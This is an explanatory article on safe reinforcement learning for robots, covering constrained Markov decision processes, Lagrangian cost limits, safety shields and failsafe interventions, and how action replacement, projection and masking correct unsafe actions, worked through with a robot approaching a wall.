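# Reinforcement learning under safety constraints: correcting unsafe actions, reducing failsafe interventions, and learning constraints from demonstrations

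## What are safety constraints and failsafe interventions in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers use it to train walking robots and flying drones, where some errors can injure people or break machines. Safe reinforcement learning adds rules, called safety constraints, for the agent to respect while it pursues the reward, such as a minimum distance from people or a maximum speed. In a failsafe intervention, a simple backup controller takes over and stops the machine when the agent is about to break a constraint.

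### Learning by trial and error

At each time step the agent observes a state, such as the position and speed of a robot, and picks an action, such as an acceleration. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The mathematical name for this arrangement is a Markov decision process; "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on what came before. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is the policy, written π and usually a neural network. One run of the task is an episode, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

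J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

E is the average over all randomness in the episode, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common value, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

The agent starts without knowing which actions are dangerous, and its first policy acts more or less at random. Training then makes actions more likely if they turned out well and less likely if they turned out badly. A robot therefore has to hit a wall before it can learn to avoid collisions. One collision is rarely enough, because it is a single noisy sample among thousands and the agent must also learn which of the preceding actions caused it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) notes that an ordinary agent "executes undesired actions multiple times".

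Violations do not always stop once the agent is good at its task. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat while keeping its base at least 0.4 m above the ground. Their baseline was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. When trained on the task reward alone, PPO learned to squat but broke the height limit.

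Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks the rule can make it safer, but Mestres and colleagues found that the right penalty size depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it beforehand. In the squatting task, PPO with a well-chosen penalty was about as safe and as capable as the constrained method they propose. In a second experiment, with a drone dodging obstacles, PPO still sacrificed safety for higher return despite penalties for collisions and near misses, and larger penalties made its training unstable.

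### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard alternative keeps safety out of the reward altogether. A constrained Markov decision process has a second signal, the cost, which the environment issues alongside the reward. In a navigation task the cost might be 1 for every step that the robot spends in a hazardous area and 0 otherwise. The expected discounted cost J_C(π) has the same form as the expected return, with costs in place of rewards, and somebody sets a limit d on it. The problem, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write it, is then:

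maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Most algorithms for this problem descend from the Lagrangian method, an old technique for optimisation under constraints. It folds the constraint back into the objective with a multiplier λ, which acts as a price on cost:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

If λ stayed fixed, this would be the penalty approach again. The difference is that the algorithm adjusts λ during training. After each round it measures the cost of the current policy and applies the update

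λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d))

where η is a small step size. Suppose the limit is 25, the policy costs 40 and η is 0.01. The multiplier then rises by 0.15, and the next policy update weighs cost more heavily. Once the cost falls below 25, the multiplier comes down again and leaves the agent more room to pursue reward. In theory there is a value of λ at which the best policy for L also solves the constrained problem.

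The multiplier responds late because it adds up past violations, so it is still low when the cost first overshoots and still high after the cost has come down. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues identified this as the behaviour of a badly tuned integral controller, which reacts only to accumulated error, and showed the cost and multiplier swinging up and down throughout a training run. They damped the swings by adding two terms to the update, one that responds to the current violation and one that responds to how fast the cost is rising. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the instability as a broadly recognised challenge, even for methods with a single multiplier.

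In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested how well these updates keep to a limit. They made 2,480 training runs on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark suite of simulated robots with built-in cost signals, and compared three multipliers: the best fixed value, the plain update above, and a version of the update of Stooke and colleagues. In one task, where a robot drives to a goal past hazards, all three finished above the limit of 25, with average costs of 25.5, 25.5 and 30.8. In another, a fixed multiplier chosen for the same limit produced a cost of only 4.8. Results also varied widely between repetitions of the same run, so a method that met the limit on average could still produce individual policies that exceeded it. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the third method, since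 Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting and switched off the term that responds to rising cost. Still, their description of Lagrangian methods as "not strict constraint enforcers by design" fits all three.

### Soft, probabilistic and hard constraints

Even if training works perfectly and the policy meets its limit exactly, the policy could still cause accidents, because the limit applies to the average cost over many episodes. Researchers often set the limit, d, to 25 in Safety Gymnasium, where an episode typically lasts 1,000 steps. If each step in a hazard has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, a robot that spends 25 steps of every episode in a hazard meets the limit. So does a robot that avoids hazards for 39 episodes and spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in one, because it also averages 25 steps per episode.

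*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a small example to show the difference between limiting average damage and limiting damage in every episode. An agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the damage. If the limit is an average of c units per episode, the best policy that uses a fixed probability at each step goes left with probability c/(1 + c), or 5/6 when c = 5. The average damage is then exactly 5 units, but about one episode in six has none and about one in six has ten units or more. A policy that must keep the damage at or below 5 units in every episode goes left five times and then right, and earns the same average reward.

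*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) provides the usual vocabulary for these differences, distinguishing three levels of safety. A hard constraint holds at every time step. A probabilistic constraint holds with at least a stated probability p. With a soft constraint, the method only encourages compliance, and the paper places limits on expected cost at this level, along with simple penalties.

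Probabilistic constraints need careful reading, because the probability may refer to a single step or to a whole episode. A 99% chance of safety at each step sounds strict. If the steps were independent, though, a robot would get through 1,000 of them without a violation less than once in 20,000 episodes. For safety in practice the episode is usually the more telling unit, and here there is a useful link to expected cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the inequality

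P(at least one unsafe state in the episode) ≤ E[number of unsafe states in the episode]

An undiscounted cost limit of 0.01 therefore guarantees that at most one episode in a hundred contains a violation. A limit of 25 puts no useful bound on the fraction of episodes with violations, because that fraction can't exceed 1.

A low probability of violation does not guarantee a low expected cost. A robot that gets stuck in a hazard for 1,000 steps in one episode out of a hundred, and is otherwise faultless, satisfies a probabilistic constraint of 99% per episode, yet its expected cost is 10. Mestres and colleagues prove more generally that the two formulations are not equivalent. They also found that training directly on the probabilistic version tended to stall, possibly because the agent learns little from a signal that only indicates whether a whole episode was safe. In their experiments, they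 used a suitably tight cost limit instead.

Setting the limit on expected cost to zero in theory turns a constrained Markov decision process into a problem with a hard constraint. Costs are never negative, so a policy with an expected cost of zero has, with probability one, no violations. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) distinguish hard from soft constraints in this way in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that no positive amount of cost is acceptable where any cost means catastrophe, and they trained ten established algorithms and their own with a limit of zero. On an easy task, a hopping robot with a speed limit, several algorithms achieved zero violations. On a harder task, in which a car-like robot must reach a goal among many hazards, the share of episodes without a violation ranged from 15% to 89%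 across the algorithms. The algorithm that reached 89% had a negative reward because it stayed fairly safe by failing at the task, while SB-TRPO reached 66% with a positive reward.

Part of the explanation is that, with a limit of zero, the measured cost can never be below the limit, so the multiplier can only rise. Its starting value therefore matters a great deal, because a value that is too low permits unsafe behaviour and one that is too high leaves the agent permanently overcautious. Wagner and colleagues also point to rare cost signals and noisy estimates, which affect every method that learns safety from experience. They recommend a separate safeguard when the policy is deployed. They report figures only for the finished policy and assume that training takes place in simulation, where a crash does no harm.

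A hard constraint in the full sense also applies during training. Krasowski and colleagues call only methods that achieve this "provably safe", and these methods require a model that covers all of the real system's possible safety-relevant behavior. Soft constraints need no model, which makes them attractive where unsafe actions do little damage. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision on the road or a breach of voltage limits in a power grid. A soft constraint is enough for recoverable violations such as briefly exceeding a speed limit.

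### What a failsafe intervention costs

Methods with hard constraints commonly rely on a failsafe controller, a fixed rather than learned program that brings the system to a state in which it can safely remain. For a robot arm or a small mobile robot, that state is normally a standstill. But in one benchmark task, some buttons become forbidden as soon as the robot touches them, so a robot that stops on one violates the constraint by staying there.

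The failsafe controller usually works inside a shield, which checks each action the policy proposes and changes any action it cannot verify as safe. A failsafe intervention occurs only when the failsafe controller takes over from the policy. The shield may also make smaller changes that don't count as failsafe interventions, such as slightly reducing an acceleration and letting the robot continue.

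Failsafe interventions prevent harm, but engineers still want few of them. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list their drawbacks: sudden braking and high torques are uncomfortable for people nearby and hard on the machine, and a robot needs time to get going again after a full stop. They measured how often interventions occur in a simulated task in which a robot arm reaches for a target while a person moves around beside it. With a shield and ordinary PPO, the failsafe controller intervened at 2.5% of the agent's steps, or ten times in a 400-step episode, and at up to 7.5% early in training. The arm still performed the task well, so a high reward doesn't mean that interventions are rare.

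According to *Designing a Safe Robot System*, Epson's manual for users of its industrial arms, the brakes normally last about 20,000 uses, and each emergency stop also jolts the reduction gears. The training runs of Thumm and colleagues lasted a million steps, so an intervention rate of 2.5% would mean 25,000 interventions per run. If every intervention were an emergency stop on real hardware, a single run would wear out a set of brakes. That is a worst case, because a gentler stop need not engage the brakes. Epson's own pause command, for example, leaves the motors powered and the brakes off. Emergency stops also affect the layout around the arm, which, according to the manual, must allow for the fact that a moving arm cannot stop at once and leaves its normal path during the stop.

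### A robot and a wall

For example, a robot might be moving at 2 m/s straight towards a wall 2 m away. Every half second, its policy chooses an acceleration between −2 and +2 m/s², which applies until the next choice. Negative values slow the robot down. The state is the robot's distance to the wall and its speed. The hard constraint is that the robot must never hit the wall, even early in training. Its failsafe controller brakes at 2 m/s² until the robot stops.

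Here the constraint fits in one line and anyone can check it. How to enforce it from the first training step without constantly stopping the robot is still an open question. Other constraints are harder to write down. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car merging onto a motorway, where the proper gap to the next car depends on speed, traffic and weather. Competent drivers keep that gap without having seen a formula for it. An agent that is to drive among them has to find this unwritten constraint before it can enforce it, and the question is how.

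## How does a shield keep a policy safe while it is still learning?

When engineers can write down a constraint, as with the robot and the wall, a shield can enforce it from the first training step. It uses a model of the machine to compute where each proposed action could lead. The policy can be untrained because the proof of safety depends only on the shield and its model.

### Verified actions

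A shield must check more than whether the next state satisfies the constraint. Suppose the robot, 2 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, accelerates at 2 m/s². Half a second later it is 0.75 m from the wall and still satisfies the constraint. But it is now moving at 3 m/s and needs 2.25 m to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever the policy does next. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases safety on invariance: the system must stay within a set of states in which some available action always keeps it in the set.

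Krasowski and colleagues write the shield's check as a safety function φ, which takes a state s and an action a:

φ(s, a) = 1 if the shield has verified a in s, and 0 otherwise

The safe action set contains every action that passes:

A_φ(s) = { a : φ(s, a) = 1 }

The shield may verify an action only if every state s′ that could follow it, under any disturbance in the model, satisfies the constraint and has at least one action in A_φ(s′).

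Safety then follows by induction, provided the system starts in a state that satisfies the constraint and has at least one verified action. The shield allows only verified actions, so the next state also satisfies the constraint and has a verified action. The same reasoning applies at every later step, however bad the policy's proposals are.

The definition is circular, because whether an action passes now depends on which actions will pass later. In an episode of fixed length, the circularity ends at the last state, which only has to satisfy the constraint. Otherwise, the shield needs a set of safe states in which the system can stay indefinitely. Engineers can compute a large set of this kind beforehand, and the shield then only has to check that the next state is in it. Alternatively, the shield can use a small set, predict several steps ahead, and require the predicted path to end in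 that set.

The exact reachable set of a real machine is usually too complicated to compute, so the shield uses a larger, simpler set that encloses it. The shield therefore sometimes rejects safe actions, which restricts the policy and may reduce its reward. This error is acceptable, but accepting an unsafe action is not, because the induction would fail at that step and later steps would not be guaranteed safe either. The proof alone doesn't make a shield useful, since it would also hold for a shield that approved only braking.

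### Safe accelerations for the robot

In the example of the robot and the wall, the failsafe controller brakes at b = 2 m/s², so a robot moving at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. An acceleration a is safe exactly when the robot's stopping distance at the end of the half-second step is no greater than its remaining distance to the wall.

By then the robot's speed is 2 + 0.5a. It has travelled 1 + 0.125a metres, which leaves a gap of 1 − 0.125a. The condition is therefore:

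(2 + 0.5a)² / 4 ≤ 1 − 0.125a

This simplifies to a(a + 10) ≤ 0, which holds for a between −10 and 0. The robot cannot brake harder than 2 m/s², so its safe accelerations run from −2 to 0. If an untrained policy picked uniformly at random between −2 and +2, the shield would reject half its proposals in this state.

If the policy picks 0, the robot ends up 1 m from the wall, still at 2 m/s, and needs exactly 1 m to stop. The same calculation for this new state leaves a single safe action, full braking at −2. The induction still holds because it requires only that the safe action set not be empty.

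So far we have assumed that the shield has perfect information. If the measured gap can be wrong by up to 0.2 m, the shield must assume that the wall is 0.2 m closer than it appears. The right-hand side of the inequality becomes 0.8 − 0.125a, and the range of safe accelerations shrinks to about −2 to −0.33, so the robot must brake immediately. If the measurement is actually correct, the shield rejects accelerations between −0.33 and 0 even though they are safe.

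### The shielded trajectory

A robot arm working next to a person is harder to shield, because the person moves unpredictably and the arm has six joints. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) checks one trajectory at a time instead of computing the whole set of safe actions. In the simulated system, the policy chooses a new target for the joints every 200 ms. The shield runs every 4 ms, so it checks each action up to 50 times while the arm carries it out. These repeated checks make the shield less restrictive, because it does not have to account in advance for everything the person might do during the action.

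Thumm and colleagues later generalised the procedure to other robots. At each check, the shield does the following:

1. It takes one 4 ms step of the intended trajectory, which is the movement that the policy's action calls for.
2. It appends a complete failsafe trajectory, which brings the arm to a standstill. The two parts together form the shielded trajectory.
3. For each short interval of the shielded trajectory, it computes all the space that the arm could occupy and all the space that the person could occupy.
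4. It checks whether the two spaces intersect in any interval.
5. If they never do, the arm executes the step. If they do, the arm follows the failsafe trajectory that passed the previous check.

A verified failsafe trajectory is always available in the last step, because the previous check approved one that starts where the arm is now. The arm begins at rest, which counts as an invariably safe state, meaning that the system can stay in it forever without breaking the constraint. Every failsafe trajectory ends in such a state, so the guarantee has no time limit. The arm does not always have to stop completely, because the shield keeps checking new intended trajectories while the arm brakes and switches to the first one that passes.

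To bound the person's movements, Thumm and Althoff use an industrial safety standard that puts the maximum speed of any body part at 2 m/s. They enclose the person's limbs and the links of the arm in capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) because a computer can test these for overlap quickly. One check takes 0.5 ms on average.

The failsafe trajectory brakes harshly by design, which makes interventions unpleasant but allows the arm to work close to people. In ordinary motion the joints accelerate by at most 2 rad/s², but the failsafe trajectory may use 10. From the top joint speed of 2 rad/s, the arm can therefore stop in a little over 0.2 s, during which a person's hand could move about 45 cm. With the gentler limits, stopping would take more than 1.1 s and the hand could move over 2 m, so the shield would hardly ever let the arm move near a person.

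In simulations with recorded human movements, an agent without a shield caused a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes, and the shielded agent caused none. In roughly 10% of the shielded episodes, the simulated person still walked into the stationary arm. Thumm and Althoff count these as safe collisions because their constraint requires only that the robot stop before any contact. Krasowski and colleagues point out that safety specifications are often weakened in this way to exclude violations that others cause and the agent cannot prevent.

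### Ways to verify an action

The shield for the arm uses set-based reachability, which pushes whole sets of states forward in time. Other shields use the same induction but verify actions differently. Krasowski and colleagues and Schoellig and colleagues compare the main methods, which differ in what they assume and in how the computation grows:

| Method | What it assumes | How the computation grows |
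|---|---|---|
| Set-based reachability | A model with bounded disturbances; sets of particular shapes | Polynomially with the number of state variables, for most shapes |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | A model with bounded disturbances; unsafe regions can have any shape | Exponentially with the number of state variables |
| Control barrier function | A suitable function, which someone has to find; usually a system in which the action enters linearly | Little work at each step, but finding the function can be exponential |
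| Predictive control | A model and a small set in which the system can stay safe | An optimisation over the whole prediction at each step; often restricted to linear models when the system is fast |
| Model checking | A small, finite number of states; a constraint written in temporal logic | Exponentially with the number of states when building the checker, and with the length of the formula when using it |

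Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backwards from the constraint to find every state from which the worst possible disturbance can force a violation, whatever the controller does. All other states are safe. This gives the largest possible safe set, up to numerical error, so the method rejects the fewest safe actions. But it divides the state space into a grid, and Krasowski and colleagues considered it infeasible beyond four state variables. Engineers traditionally spent minutes to hours computing the set before the robot started work.

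Much of that delay is now gone. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved a problem with four state variables in 16 ms on a single graphics processor. A robot with such simple dynamics can therefore recompute its safe set whenever the wind or the obstacles change. The number of state variables is still a limit. Their grid had 31 points per variable, or about a million cells in total. An arm with six joints has twelve state variables, a position and a speed for each joint, and would need nearly 10¹⁸ cells at the same resolution.

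Neural networks can replace the grid, but the guarantee is lost. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate results on problems with up to 80 dimensions. But a network that is accurate overall may still label some unsafe states as safe. *ConDR* (2026) notes that neural methods recover the exact solution only as their error vanishes over the whole domain. It therefore trains the network towards an unsafe region larger than the true one, so that errors are more likely to be cautious.

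A control barrier function gives each state a number h, which is zero or positive in the safe set. For the robot, h can be the spare distance (the gap minus the braking distance), which is 1 m at the start. The shield limits the share of h that the robot may use up in one step. If the robot may use all of h, the safe accelerations again run from −2 to 0. If it may use only half, at least 0.5 m must remain after the step, and the upper limit drops to about −0.88, so the robot starts to brake earlier than it needs to. The function is obvious in this example, but *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection Using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2023) notes that a suitable one is often hard to find, especially with moving obstacles, and that many of those in use exclude a large number of safe states.

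Instead of computing the safe set, predictive control searches at each step for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the policy's proposal and ends in a small set where a simple controller can keep the system safe. The search can find escape routes that a fixed failsafe controller lacks. For example, an arm whose failsafe controller can only brake along its path must reject a movement that would have been safe with a swerve. For nonlinear systems, however, the search is a hard optimisation problem, and Kochdumper and colleagues add that engineers usually cannot build process noise and measurement errors directly into it. Set-based reachability is therefore the more natural choice for arms and vehicles among moving obstacles. Model checking suits small problems with rules about the order of events, and researchers have mostly applied it to simplified worlds such as grids.

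### How well the model covers reality

All of these methods prove something about a model, and the proof applies to the real machine only if the model covers everything relevant that the machine and its surroundings can do. In the button task of the Safety Gym benchmark, for example, stopping is not always safe, so Thumm and colleagues left the buttons out of the shield. The shielded agents kept violating the button rule but avoided every other collision. The researchers also gave the shield the exact position of every obstacle, although the policy had only simulated distance sensors. Obstacles can hide one another from such sensors, and a shield that allowed for hidden obstacles would have been more restrictive. The agents therefore avoided other collisions partly because the shield had information that a real robot might not have.

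Sufficient coverage is called conformance. For avoiding collisions, the most important form requires the model's reachable set to contain the real system's reachable set at every time step and in every situation in which the system may operate. If the model cannot reach the wall, neither can the real robot. A conformant model need not be precise. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) starts from a simple model and adds just enough uncertainty for it to reproduce all the measured behaviour. The model needs enough uncertainty for the safety proof to apply to the real system, but too much makes the shield reject actions needlessly.

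Measurements can show that a model is not conformant, but they cannot fully establish that it is, because engineers can only check a finite number of samples, as *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) notes. Lützow and colleagues partly address this by bounding the probability that new behaviour falls outside the model. The bound does not assume a particular probability distribution, but the new behaviour must come from the same distribution as the data. So when a model comes from measurements, even a hard guarantee depends on a probabilistic guarantee that the model covers the system's behaviour.

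*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield that learns a model of the system's dynamics during training and estimates how uncertain that model is. The shield lets the policy act only if a backup controller could return the system to a known safe set with high probability. The failure probabilities allowed at each step add up, so a 1% limit on the total risk over 1,000 steps allows 0.001% per step. The method needs a backup controller and a safe set from the start, and its guarantee applies only once the learned model is well calibrated.

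### Why calibrated margins fail

A learning policy is especially difficult for any model based on data, because the policy keeps changing the distribution of states and actions. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) measured how much this harms a shield that uses a Koopman model, which adds quantities to the state so that the dynamics become approximately linear. A control barrier function then checks each action, with a safety margin for the model's error. The usual margin covers 95% of the errors on data recorded from a separate data-collection policy.

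On new episodes of the collection policy, the margin covered 94% to 96% of the errors, as intended. On the policies that reinforcement learning produced, coverage fell as low as 3% for simulated quadrotors, and to 0.2% for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Coverage fell because the collection policy took almost the same action every time it was in a given state. A regression on such data cannot separate the effect of an action from the effect of the state in which it occurs. The model even got the sign of the effect wrong for one of the four quadrotor motors.

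Recalibrating the margin on the new policy's own episodes restored coverage but made the margins 5 to 13 times larger, so some exceeded the correction the motors could deliver. Collecting the original data with much more random variation worked better and raised typical coverage on the quadrotors to between 88% and 96%. On the walking and running robots, coverage stayed between about 50% and 70%, probably because the model represents contact with the ground poorly.

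Kushwaha and Biron therefore base the final guarantee on tests of the finished policy and shield together, rather than on the model. Before testing, they fix a list of margins, typically from eight times the calibrated value down to zero. They run 300 new episodes with the largest margin, and if at most eight are unsafe, they move to the next largest. At the first failure, they stop and keep the last margin that passed. If the true rate of unsafe episodes at a margin exceeds 5%, the procedure has at most a 5% chance of certifying that margin, however wrong the model is. The procedure certified 68 of 80 policies, and none of the 68 exceeded the 5% limit in 200 further episodes.

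Many quadrotor policies passed with no margin because they rarely came near the boundary of the safe set, so the model's errors seldom mattered. The walking robot, however, constantly ran close to its speed limit, and 80% of its episodes were unsafe with the calibrated margin. The certified margins reduced this to 0.1%, but the average return fell from 2,546 to 318, largely because the robot moved slowly.

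One unsafe episode in twenty is a lenient standard for a machine that can injure people, but certifying a risk of one in a thousand with the same confidence would take about 3,000 episodes without a violation. The certificate also applies only to the conditions tested. A quadrotor 5% heavier than the one in the model broke its altitude limit in every episode of the three-dimensional tasks. Including such quadrotors in the test episodes led to larger margins, which cut the heavier quadrotors' failure rate to between 0% and 16%.

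The certificate covers one fixed policy, so it does not apply during training, when every update changes the policy. In one quadrotor task, training with the shield produced 5.7 violations per 1,000 steps, compared with 13.8 with a reward penalty and 24.5 with a Lagrangian method. The shield made violations less frequent but did not enforce a hard constraint.

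## How do action replacement and action projection correct an unsafe action?

When a shield rejects an unsafe action, it must substitute another. Action replacement substitutes any action verified as safe, usually without regard to what the policy proposed. Action projection substitutes the verified action closest to the policy's proposal. Both methods prevent the unsafe action, but they leave the robot in different positions and give the policy different experience to learn from.

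### Action replacement

Krasowski and colleagues write replacement as a rule with two cases. If the policy proposes action a in state s, then:

executed action = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise

Here φ is the safety function, and ψ is a replacement function that returns an action from the safe action set A_φ(s). Because ψ depends only on the state, the size of the policy's error does not affect the replacement.

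The shield can replace an unsafe action with one drawn uniformly at random from the safe action set or with the failsafe controller's action. In the second case, every correction is a failsafe intervention. Random replacement requires computing the safe action set, whereas the failsafe controller supplies a single verified action. When there is no time to compute the set, as with a robot arm next to a moving person, failsafe replacement is the only feasible choice.

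*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) presented one of the earliest shields with a hard guarantee, and it used action replacement. As Krasowski and colleagues describe it, the shield verified actions by model checking. The policy submitted a ranked list of actions, and the shield executed the highest-ranked safe one, or a random safe action if none on the list was safe. Shao and colleagues (2021) later used a shield that tried random actions near the unsafe one and executed the closest that passed, or a failsafe action if none did. This is also replacement, but the result is close to projection because the shield picks theAction nearest to the original.

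### Action projection

Projection chooses the executed action ã by solving an optimisation problem at each step:

minimise ½‖ã − a‖² subject to φ(s, ã) = 1

Action projection leaves a safe action unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe action, which lies on the boundary of the safe action set. Suppose a policy outputs an action that would accelerate a wheeled robot at 1.5 m/s² towards a wall and at 1 m/s² along it, and the only constraint is that the robot must not accelerate towards the wall. Projection removes the acceleration towards the wall and keeps the acceleration along it, whereas a failsafe stop would cancel both.

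How hard the problem is to solve depends on the form of the safety check. With a control barrier function h, it becomes a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. The dynamics must have the form ṡ = m(s) + b(s)ã, where ṡ is the rate of change of the state, m(s) is the change that happens anyway and b(s)ã is the effect of the action. The program is then:

minimise ½‖ã − a‖² subject to ∇h(s) · (m(s) + b(s)ã) ≥ −k h(s), with ã within the machine's limits

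The left side of the constraint is the rate at which h changes, and the constant k limits how fast h may fall.

For the robot 2 m from the wall at 2 m/s, h is the gap minus the braking distance, or 1 m. It changes at −2 − ã metres per second. With k = 1 the constraint is −2 − ã ≥ −1, so ã can be at most −1, and the shield changes a proposed +1.5 to −1. The limit rises to 0 with k = 2 and to +1 with k = 3. The +1 limit is safe only if the shield solves the program again almost immediately, because a robot that held +1 for the full half-second could no longer stop in time. A shield that acts in long steps therefore has to limit how much of the margin the robot uses over the whole step.

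Some projection methods offer no hard guarantee. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal and colleagues, 2018) proposed a safety layer at the end of the policy network, a method that Krasowski and colleagues classify as probabilistic. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) points out that such layers try to prevent violations only at the next time step. In the wall example, such a layer would accept +1.5, because the robot would not hit the wall until the step after that.

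Obstacles make projection harder because the safe action set may no longer be convex. A car that can pass an obstacle on the left or right may have two equally close safe actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) rule this out by assuming a convex set, and note that engineers commonly build convex sets inside the true safe set anyway. Kochdumper and colleagues handle the general case. Their shield computes the reachable set for all actions at once, tracks which action leads where, and excludes every action whose outcomes could overlap an obstacle. A mixed-integer program, which can choose between separate regions, then finds the smallest correction.

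### Action masking

Masking restricts the policy to verified actions before it chooses. If the actions form a short list, the shield sets the probability of the unsafe ones to zero and scales up the rest. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues compress the whole range of actions into the safe range. For the robot, this maps the interval from −2 to 2 onto the interval from −2 to 0, so +1.5 becomes −0.25. It also changes safe actions the policy proposes, such as −1, which becomes −1.5.

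Their formula works only for box-shaped sets with a common centre. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) extends masking to general convex sets and tests three masks on four benchmarks. The ray mask, which moves actions along straight lines towards the centre of the safe set, was one of the two best. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) adapts the ray mask and projection for training in differentiable simulators, which can calculate directly how the reward changes with the action. On three control tasks, its shielded training matched or exceeded the final performance of unshielded training.

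### One unsafe proposal, three corrections

Suppose the policy proposes +1.5 m/s² when the robot is 2 m from the wall at 2 m/s, where the safe accelerations run from −2 to 0. The table shows the situation half a second later, using the average of the possible draws for random replacement:

| Correction | Executed acceleration | Gap | Speed | Safe accelerations at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
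| Failsafe replacement | −2 | 1.25 m | 1 m/s | −2 to 1.12 |
| Random replacement | between −2 and 0, here −1 | 1.13 m | 1.5 m/s | −2 to −0.39 |
| Projection | 0 | 1 m | 2 m/s | −2 only |

Projection changes the current action least but leaves the least freedom afterwards. After projection, the robot must brake fully for the next second, whatever the policy proposes, and comes to rest right at the wall. After failsafe replacement, the robot has lost half its speed but may accelerate again at the next step. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, projecting a few unsafe proposals in a row also quickly shrank the safe action set. They found that small numerical errors on the boundary could leave the optimisation without a solution, so a projecting shield needs a failsafe action or an earlier plan to fall back on.

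### How corrections change the actions tried

A learning policy does not always propose the same action. It draws from a probability distribution in order to explore, and the shield changes that distribution. If an untrained policy picks uniformly between −2 and 2, half its proposals are unsafe. The three methods turn them into quite different experience:

- With failsafe replacement, half of all executed actions are exactly −2, and the average acceleration is −1.5.
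- With random replacement, the executed actions are uniform between −2 and 0, and the average is −1.
- With projection, half of all executed actions are exactly 0, and the average is −0.5.

Projection therefore concentrates the agent's experience on the boundary of the safe action set, and this effect can grow as the policy learns. Suppose the task rewards speed and the policy now proposes accelerations from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. About 84% of its proposals are unsafe, and projection changes them all to 0, so the agent rarely observes the results of gentle braking.

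Random replacement spreads the same 84% evenly over the safe range. The agent gains broad experience, but most of the actions it executes are unrelated to what its policy has learned. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that random replacement encourages exploration and discourages exploitation (using what the agent already knows). Masking has neither effect because it only rescales the policy's own distribution.

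### What to record after a correction

Reinforcement learning algorithms learn from records of single steps, each with a state, an action, the next state and a reward. After a correction there are two candidates for the action in the record, the one proposed and the one executed. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record the step. If projection has changed +1.5 to 0 and the environment has returned a reward r, they are:

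| Name | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | +1.5 | r |
| Adaption penalty | +1.5 | r minus a penalty |
| Safe action | 0 | r |
| Both | +1.5 in one record, 0 in a second | r minus a penalty in the first, r in the second |

The next state is always the one that actually followed.

Naive recording attributes the results of action 0 to the proposed action, +1.5. This is consistent if the shield counts as part of the environment, because proposing +1.5 then has the same results as proposing 0. An ordinary algorithm can learn in this modified environment without changes.

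The choice matters most for on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from actions the current policy chose. Their update formula assumes each action appears in the data about as often as the policy picks it, and recording the executed actions breaks this assumption. In the example with the untrained policy, half the records would contain exactly 0, an action that a continuous policy almost never picks. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore write that on-policy algorithms must store the proposed action.

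Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that other policies chose, including those the shield chose. They train a critic, a network that estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. Training the critic on executed actions matches each outcome to the action that produced it, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises this for shielded learning in general. However, the critic then receives no data on unsafe proposals, and Markgraf and colleagues note that its estimates outside the safe action set are not meaningful.

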